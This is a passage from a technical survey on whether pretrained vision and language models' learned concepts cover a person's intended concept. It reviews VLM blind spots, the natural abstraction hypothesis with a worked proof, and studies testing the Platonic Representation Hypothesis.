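| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 88.9% | 52.0% |

The ranges are uncertain for some models, and the study didn't include the strongest models of late 2026. Still, the Gemini results show that at least some VLMs can now count up to about 100 objects in simple pictures. All the models still have trouble counting in photographs of many objects. A tool for marking each object with a numbered tag mostly didn't help.

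Some small VLMs often have the correct count in their internal features even when they answer wrongly. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, probed four small open VLMs as they counted up to nine objects. A linear probe that output the count as a single number was unreliable, but linear classifiers with one output per count usually recovered it, almost perfectly in the best model.

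El-Shangiti and colleagues then shifted the features toward the correct count, and accuracy rose. They used the true answer to choose that direction, so the experiment shows that these features affect the answer but not that the model could have corrected itself. In a more practical test, they trained a detector to recognise likely errors and asked the model again when the detector flagged one. This raised accuracy by up to 15.6 points.

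The same gap appears in other visual tasks. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen et al., 2025) compared open VLMs with direct readouts of their own image encoders on six tasks, such as judging depth and finding the matching point in a second picture. The VLMs did far worse, often close to chance. Probes at every layer of the VLMs were about as accurate as the encoder, which suggests that the visual information is not lost on its way through the model. Adjusting the prompt helped only a little. Retraining the language model part helped most, which suggests that it was using the features poorly. The VLMs' answers also resembled those that a model gives without seeing the picture.

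A VLM's failure to mention a concept doesn't show that the concept is missing, because probes on the image encoder may still find it. *Enhancing Few Shot Vision Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (2025) notes that VLMs with billions of parameters can be worse at classification than small encoders such as CLIP, and uses the larger models' internal features instead of their written answers.

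### Rare categories and specialist domains

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five large collections of captioned pictures. They compared the counts with the performance of models trained on those collections. For CLIP models, accuracy on a concept followed

*accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of training pictures)*,

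so each tenfold increase in pictures added the same number of points. If *b* were 10 points, for example, raising accuracy from 30% to 60% would take 1,000 times as many pictures. More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in the training data.

They also built a test from 290 of the rarest categories, including eggnog and the wormsnake. All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on it than on ImageNet, some by as much as 20 points. The gap was smaller for larger models. More recent VLMs show a similar pattern. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL recognised an emotion more accurately if the word for it was common in books, in both English and Chinese.

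These tests give the model the category's name, so a model could fail because it doesn't know the name or because its visual features don't represent the category well. The difference matters because a probe doesn't need the name, and VLMs did quite well on newly described species without knowing their names.

In specialist subjects, weak visual features and poor links between names and features can both cause errors. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) compared linear probes on vision-language models' features with the models' answers in conversation, across common and specialised domains. It attributes the errors to a combination of these two weaknesses and uneven knowledge of categories. Connecting the image encoder to a language model also changed the features.

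### Larger models and more data

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 CLIP-style models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. Besides ImageNet and hair colour in CelebA, they used UrbanCars, where the task is to distinguish city cars from country cars. Both the background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can suggest the wrong answer. The rank correlations with performance were as follows:

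| | ImageNet, accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training pictures | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

When only network size changed, larger models scored on average 2.6 points higher on ImageNet but 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars' worst group, though worst-group accuracy rose about as often as it fell. ImageNet accuracy is also a poor guide to choosing a model. Three models that scored 83–85% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 31%, 74% and 86% on UrbanCars.

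Sarridis and colleagues attribute gains of up to 25 percentage points to careful selection of training pictures. That figure comes from comparing the averages for two datasets of about two billion pictures, 78.7% and 54.1%. But the dataset with the higher average also had an enhancement called reinforcement, and the models trained on it probably had a different design. A dataset made with the same kind of filtering but without reinforcement averaged 62.8%, so selection alone may account for less than half of the gain.

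A model may score low on UrbanCars even if its features encode the type of car, because the background can outweigh it, as it did in the last-layer experiments. Model size correlated at 0.52 with accuracy when the background and the second object both suggested the right answer, but at only 0.16 when both suggested the wrong one. The larger models seem to have improved more at using context than at recognising cars when the context is misleading. All of the models were much smaller than the leading commercial VLMs, so the trend may not extend to those.

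### Concepts without words

Some concepts may be clear in a model's features but have no good name in any human language. Hewitt and colleagues looked for ways to talk about such concepts in two 2025 papers, which *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* summarises. In their method, *neologism learning*, they add one new word to a language model's vocabulary and train only that word's vector until prompts containing the word produce a given set of example responses. They then ask the model what the word means.

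In an early experiment, the example responses were all terse single sentences. When asked for synonyms of the new word, Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, suggested "lack". When asked for a "lack answer" to a request for a tiramisu recipe, the model replied in a few clipped words. Asking for a "single-sentence" answer didn't produce the same terse tone. "Lack" is called a *machine-only synonym*, meaning a description that works for the model but seems odd to people. It also worked to some extent on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

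*Plug-in evaluation* tests a description by putting it back into the model and checking whether it has the same effect as the new word. The labeller needs this test, but it is not enough. "Lack" could score highly as a description of the terse responses, and the labeller would still reject it as nonsense. A phrase could also seem sensible to the labeller and fail the test.

Learning a new word wouldn't resolve the ambiguity in the tank pictures either, because a word trained on those examples could stand for "tank", "bright" or a mixture of the two. The evidence so far comes from text, and Hewitt and colleagues don't yet know when a model can describe what it has learned. A simpler way to present a candidate concept that has no name is to show the labeller pictures that fit it and pictures that don't.

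### Remedies

The right remedy depends on the kind of failure. If phrases fail to identify a concept but linear probes succeed, the encoder doesn't need to change. Koishigarina and colleagues improved CLIP's matching of attributes to objects by fitting one linear map to its text vectors, without changing either encoder. If only nonlinear probes work, a method can add products of features or use the image patches, but this allows more possible rules, so one is more likely to fit the labels by chance.

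If the features don't encode the concept at all, they have to come from somewhere else:

Domain-specific pretraining can supply specialist knowledge, but it doesn't fix every weakness of general models. BioMedCLIP and CONCH were both trained on large collections of biomedical images and text. Alhamoud and colleagues tested them first on identifying which of two conditions a chest X-ray showed, and then on deciding whether or not it showed one of them. Accuracy was 15.8 points lower on the second task for BioMedCLIP and 33.2 points lower for CONCH.

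**Combining encoders** is attractive because different training methods keep different information. *Eyes Wide Shut?* gave LLaVA features from both CLIP and DINOv2, which raised its score on MMVP from 5.5% to 16.7% without harming its ability to follow instructions. The stronger LLaVA-1.5 improved only from 24.7% to 28.0%, or five more pairs. MMVP also favours adding DINOv2, because it contains only pairs that DINOv2 distinguishes. A labeller who only needs probes can join the two lists of features.

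**Fine-tuning for the missing concept** has a mixed record. Li, Koh and Du fine-tuned CLIP on LLaVA-1.5's training data with the image encoder frozen, and it still got only 1.9% of the left-and-right pairs correct. Sammani and colleagues found that a CLIP model fine-tuned on 228,000 negated captions often retrieved unrelated pictures. The share of simple negated queries for which its top result was correct fell from 44.9% to 30.7% after fine-tuning. Another model, fine-tuned on 12 million examples, improved to 53.1%, slightly less than Sammani and colleagues' own adjustment achieved with 4,000 captions.

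Fine-tuning also requires someone to know which concept is missing and to collect examples of it.

### Do different models have the same blind spots?

Comparing the lists from two models can't reveal a concept that both lack, and models trained on web pictures often lack the same things. Udandarao and colleagues found that concept frequencies in four training collections correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.97, although the collections differed greatly in size and in how people selected the pictures. A concept that is rare in one collection is usually rare in the others.

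Models can also inherit weaknesses from a component they share. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, two VLMs built on CLIP's image encoder tended to fail on the same kinds of visual differences as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7.

If two models each have a 20% chance of missing the intended concept, and their misses have a correlation of 0.7, the chance that both miss it is 0.2² + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 15%. Adding the second model therefore reduces the risk of missing the concept by only about a quarter.

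Models trained in different ways share fewer blind spots. DINOv2 clearly distinguishes some pictures that CLIP embeds almost alike, and it encodes which patches belong together much better than MAE does. Comparing CLIP with a model trained only on images is therefore more informative than comparing it with a larger CLIP. But a search like MMVP's finds only differences that at least one of its two encoders represents. To find a difference that both miss, someone has to supply pictures that people can tell apart and check whether either model's features separate them.

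## When would a pretrained model's concepts be enough?

Blind spots would matter much less if the world itself led people and models to the same concepts. According to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the centre of a research programme by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, it largely does. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* splits the idea into two claims:

- The information about a system that matters far away from it usually fits into a short summary. For example, the effect of a gas on its surroundings depends on its temperature and pressure but hardly at all on where each molecule is.
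- Many kinds of mind will learn roughly the same summaries and use them as concepts.

Wentworth adds, in a short outline of the idea, that most human concepts work this way. Everyday language gives this some support. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word. The labeller needs a pretrained model that has likewise narrowed down the possible concepts before it sees the labelled examples.

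A critical review, *Natural Abstractions*, distinguishes between the hypothesis that minds converge on the same concepts and a particular mathematical description of those concepts. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is part of the mathematical description. It gives conditions under which one agent's concept must be available to another, but it doesn't show that any real network meets those conditions.

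### Mediation and redundancy

A *latent* is a variable that an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain its observations. An agent might have two observations, *X₁* and *X₂*, such as the detailed states of two well-separated parts of a gas.

A latent *Λ* *mediates* between them if they are independent once its value is fixed:

*P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)*.

It is *redundant* if each observation alone determines it:

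*Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)*.

A *natural latent* meets both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is very nearly one. Either part of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature precisely, and once the temperature is known, the motion of the molecules in one part gives almost no further information about the other.

Whether a variable is a natural latent depends on how the observations are divided. The bias of a die mediates between single rolls, but one roll reveals very little about the bias. If *X₁* is the first 500 rolls and *X₂* the next 500, each gives nearly the same estimate of the bias, so the bias is approximately a natural latent.

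Wentworth and Lorell prove that any mediator between two observations determines any redundant variable. Their intuition is that information can pass between the observations only through the mediator. A redundant variable is present in both observations, so the mediator must contain it.

A short argument proves the exact case. Let *M* be a mediator and *R* a redundant yes-or-no variable. Fix the value of *M*, and suppose *R* could still be "yes" with probability *p*. One person reads *R* from *X₁* and another reads it from *X₂*. The observations are independent given *M*, so the two readings are independent as well and differ with probability

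*2p(1 − p)*.

But they are readings of the same variable and can never differ. So *p* must be 0 or 1, which means *M* already determines *R*.

Suppose two agents give the same probabilities to the observations *X₁* and *X₂*, and each has a latent that mediates between those observations. If the first agent's latent is natural, it is a function of the second agent's latent, whatever that latent is. Wentworth and Lorell show that only natural latents have this guarantee, because the second agent could use *X₁* as its latent, which trivially mediates between *X₁* and *X₂*. The first agent's latent must then be readable from *X₁* alone. By the same argument, it must also be readable from *X₂* alone, which completes the redundancy condition.

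### What the theorem gives the labeller

Suppose two photographs of the same place are taken a minute apart, and each clearly shows whether there is a tank. The concept "tank" is then redundant, meaning that either photograph is enough to determine it. If the model's latents also account for everything the two photographs have in common, "tank" must be a function of those latents.

If "tank" is redundant and the model's latents mediate, those latents determine "tank". "Tank" doesn't have to be a natural latent itself. On its own it doesn't mediate, because the photographs also share the weather and the background. "Bright" is redundant too, so the model's latents also determine it under the same conditions. This gives the labeller the coverage they want, but it doesn't help them choose between the two concepts.

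The theorem guarantees that the concept is a function of the mediating latent, but that function can be arbitrarily complicated. A linear probe, an SAE feature or a short phrase therefore might not be able to pick out the concept. Even a system that merely stores the first photograph has a mediating latent, and "tank" is a function of its pixels, so the theorem gives a pretrained network no advantage over such a system. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited bandwidth to represent natural latents, because a natural latent contains no more information than any other mediator. This is reasonable, but they don't prove it.

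Real networks may also fail the mediation condition. CLIP gives nearly the same summary vector to a dog facing left and a dog facing right. Two photographs taken a second apart would usually show the dog facing the same way, so to the extent that the vector loses the dog's direction, it can't fully mediate between them. CLIP also doesn't assign probabilities to pictures, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it.

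### When the conditions fail

A natural latent doesn't always exist. Suppose it rains on half of all days in each of two towns, and their weather matches on 90% of days. All four combinations of wet and dry occur, so the only variable that can be determined without error from each town's weather alone is a constant, and a constant can't explain why the weather usually matches.

Approximate natural latents are more common. The theorem tolerates errors, measured in bits of remaining uncertainty. If the redundancy error is *ε_red* and the mediation error is *ε_med*, the mediator determines the redundant variable to within

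*ε_med + 2ε_red*.

In the two-town example, the first town's weather mediates exactly, but knowing the second town's weather still leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the first's. The bound is then 0.94 bits, which guarantees almost nothing about a variable with only 1 bit of uncertainty.

Wentworth and Lorell's own example works better. Someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority result of the first, so the bias determines that result to within about 0.12 bits. An error this size would still be too large for a rare concept. If 1% of pictures show a tank, the uncertainty about whether a picture shows one is only 0.081 bits before anyone looks at it, so latents could meet a bound of 0.12 bits while containing no information about tanks.

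The person and the model must also give the same probabilities to the observations, because the proof requires the two readings of the concept to match under the model's probabilities as well as the person's. The person and the model don't have to agree about everything else. A model trained on a collection with no tanks at night may give very different probabilities from a person who has seen tanks at night.

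Redundancy can disappear when the world changes. Once surgeons could restart hearts, for example, a stopped heart alone no longer showed that someone had died. Concept extrapolation is needed most in cases like this, where the theorem no longer applies.

### Harm and consent

Most of these examples are physical. Since the early discussions of the hypothesis, people have argued about whether it extends to moral and social concepts.

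Defenders distinguish people's values from the things those values are about. People with different tastes still share the concept "food", and people who disagree about how much liberty matters seem to be disagreeing about the same thing. A rough test is whether others can grasp a concept from a few examples without a definition. Human values do better on this test than evolutionary fitness, which people often misunderstand until they see the formal definition.

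Critics reply that the concept of justice depends on human instincts and history, whereas the concept of a tree depends mostly on trees. A learner that studied only the situations people call "just" might draw a different boundary. Concepts also vary with people's tools and purposes. Traditional Polynesian navigators track their progress by imagining a third island, besides their origin and destination, and following its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, although it was sometimes imaginary. Under American law, land ownership once extended upwards without limit, but this changed when aircraft made it inconvenient.

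The critics' examples are persuasive evidence that the physical world alone doesn't fix every concept. But pretrained models also learn from what people write. If enough people use a concept, it helps to predict their words and actions, even if it began as a historical accident. A weaker hypothesis might also be enough for the labeller. Even if the world doesn't single out one set of concepts, a model might learn a set that includes the labeller's and is small enough to search.

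Consent is hard to fit to the theorem's conditions. Suppose the two observations are a signed form and the patient's behaviour during treatment. A signature obtained by threats can look the same as one given freely, so the form alone doesn't show whether the patient consented, and redundancy fails. A court's judgment and a newspaper report of it would give the same answer, but the variable they share is what the court decided, which is related to consent but not the same concept.

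Some kinds of harm come closer to meeting the theorem's condition. For example, a broken leg shows both in an X-ray and in how a person walks. But whether losing a job harmed someone depends partly on what would otherwise have happened, and two records of the event may both fail to show that. A model could still learn concepts like this well, but the theorem gives little reason to expect it.

### Do models converge on the same features?

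If many kinds of mind learn the same concepts, different networks should develop similar features. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. They called this the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

Their main evidence came from 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions. For each image, they found the ten most similar images according to a vision model, and the ten captions most similar to its own according to a language model. The score is the average share of these neighbours that match:

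*average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / 10*.

Random pairing would give 10/1,023, or about 1%. The overlap tended to grow as the models became more capable.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found problems with other measures of similarity. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares the tables of similarities between all pairs of inputs. Its score for unrelated features rises with the number of dimensions, so wider networks look more alike. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs that could match by chance.

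To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times, recomputed the best match each time, and took the score *τ* that only 5% of the shuffled results exceeded. The calibrated score is

*(observed − τ) / (1 − τ)*,

or zero if this is negative. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. For neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are near one another, but found little evidence that they converge on the overall geometry.

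*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that also ignores distances, the share of links that two models' *minimum spanning trees* have in common. Each tree connects all 1,024 inputs using 1,023 links with the smallest possible total length. After calibration, this share also tended to grow with model size.

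You and colleagues then gave each shared link a weight that depends on how closely its lengths *d_A* and *d_B* agree:

*exp( −|log(d_A / d_B)| / t )*.

With *t* at 0.1, a link whose lengths differ by 10% counts for 0.39, and the scores fell to 39% of their original level for neighbours and 35% for trees. With *t* at 0.01, the same link counts for less than 0.0001, so the near-zero scores are unsurprising. Better evidence is that the scores' growth with model size also flattened as the test became stricter.

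### The calibration may cause the loss

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that calibrating the best match over layers can remove a real trend. Under random pairing, the expected neighbour overlap is the same for every pair of layers, but expected CKA varies between layers because it depends on how many directions the features effectively use. The layers with the most such directions therefore tend to determine *τ*.

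Suppose a small model's best match scores 0.5 and *τ* is 0.1. Its calibrated score is 0.4/0.9, or 0.44. A larger model's best match scores 0.6, but another of its layers raises *τ* to 0.4. Its calibrated score is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33, so the larger model appears less similar.

Shi and colleagues measured how CKA with vision models changed with size in four families of language model. A value of 1 means that the score always rose with size, and −1 that it always fell:

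| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they calibrated CKA at a fixed layer instead, the trend kept the same direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. That seems right, although the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA results rest on only three model sizes each.

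Even the neighbour result depends on how researchers prepare the features. In BLOOMZ's middle layers, the trend in neighbour overlap was 0.84 with the preparation used in the original Platonic study, but −0.92 when Shi and colleagues only scaled the features to equal length. The trees are also not fully independent of the neighbour result, because a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and such links made up about 88% of the links that two models shared.

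*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) raises a different doubt: similar architectures can evidently produce similar features without learning anything about the world. The paper compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems. Their average similarity, measured by CKA, was 0.612, but versions with random weights scored 0.864. Neighbour overlap was also higher without training, at 0.592 against 0.435.

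This affects comparisons between language models reading the same text more than comparisons between images and captions. An untrained vision model and an untrained language model receive different inputs and have learned nothing that connects them. Agreement between their trained versions is therefore better evidence that both have learned something about the same world.

### What shared neighbours imply for a list of concepts

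The agreement between images and captions is well above chance but still small. When Shi and colleagues enlarged a set of captioned photographs from 256 to 16,384, the median overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in vision and language models fell from 9.1% to 0.85%. The overlap expected by chance fell even faster, so the measured overlap rose from about twice the chance level to 14 times. But even in the smallest set, fewer than one of the ten neighbours matched on average. A larger set contains closer neighbours and so tests finer distinctions, which probably explains at least part of the fall in overlap.

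Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation for shared neighbours. They assume that each input has a few attributes from a long list, and that a network's features are a weighted sum of one direction per attribute, plus noise. In the simplest case, each input has *k* equally weighted attributes of this kind. If two inputs share *s* of them, their cosine similarity is

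*s/k, give or take an error B*.

Noise in the features and overlap between the directions both contribute to *B*. With 20 attributes per input and an error of at most 0.1, two pictures that share 12 attributes have a similarity between 0.5 and 0.7, while two that share four have a similarity between 0.1 and 0.3. Any network with the same attributes would therefore give the first pair a higher similarity, even if it represented the attributes by completely different directions.

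This shows that a shared inventory would produce shared neighbours. The reverse doesn't follow, because the model assumes that every network uses the same attributes.

Two networks can agree on which pictures are closest to each other and still differ in which concepts a linear probe can find. Suppose one network places four pictures on a straight line in order of brightness, at −4, −1, 1 and 4. Another keeps those positions but adds heights of 0.8, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.8, so the pictures lie on a gentle curve. For each picture, the other three are in the same order of closeness in both networks. But a linear probe can separate the two middle pictures from the two extremes only on the curve, so "moderately bright" is a linear concept only in the second network.

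Shared neighbours imply that copying the label of the most similar labelled picture will often give similar answers in both networks. They are less informative about distinctions between pictures that both networks place close together, such as pictures of left-facing and right-facing dogs.

Bangachev and colleagues also compared the networks' inventories more directly, by training SAEs on 30 sets of features from 24 models. Neighbour overlap was usually higher between the SAE features than between the original ones, especially for models trained on different kinds of data. When they found the best one-to-one match between the entries of two dictionaries, the correlation was thousands of standard deviations above the result for shuffled inputs. This is encouraging because SAE dictionaries vary between training runs, but it only rules out a chance resemblance and doesn't show that any particular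 concept has a close match.

Agreement was weaker for rare concepts. Among English words, neighbour overlap fell roughly linearly as *1/√frequency* rose. We would expect this if noise in the features shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples, so that a word 100 times rarer has ten times as much noise. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, so larger ones may agree about more words. But a labeller with a specialised concept shouldn't rely on agreement measured on common concepts.

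### Concepts that models share with each other

Networks can share a concept that people don't have, like some of the labellings in *Task Discovery*, and they can also agree when they are wrong. In Usama and Chang's experiment, CKA was 0.897 on problems most models failed and 0.830 on problems most models solved. Mathematics was an exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. These scores are uncalibrated, and with only about 200 problems in each group, the number of dimensions probably inflates them. The difference is modest, but it is a reason not to treat agreement between models as a sign that they have understood correctly.

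Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, connect this to an older puzzle in the philosophy of mind. Suppose a brain state normally occurs when someone sees a dog, but a horse in poor light also triggers it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked why the state should mean "dog", so that the horse triggers it by mistake, instead of "dog, or horse in poor light". A record of what triggers the state can't settle this, because it fits both meanings. Landau and Keren argue that comparing two networks' features doesn't settle it either, since both can have the same ambiguity.

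A common view in philosophy is that a state's meaning depends on its function, which determines what counts as an error. In the labeller's task, the labeller decides what counts as an error. Two networks might have matching features that respond to both real tanks and inflatable decoys. Responding to a decoy is a mistake if the labeller is training a system to count an enemy's weapons, but correct if the system has to find everything that looks like a tank from the air. The networks match equally well in both cases, and only the labeller can say which answer is right for a picture of a decoy.
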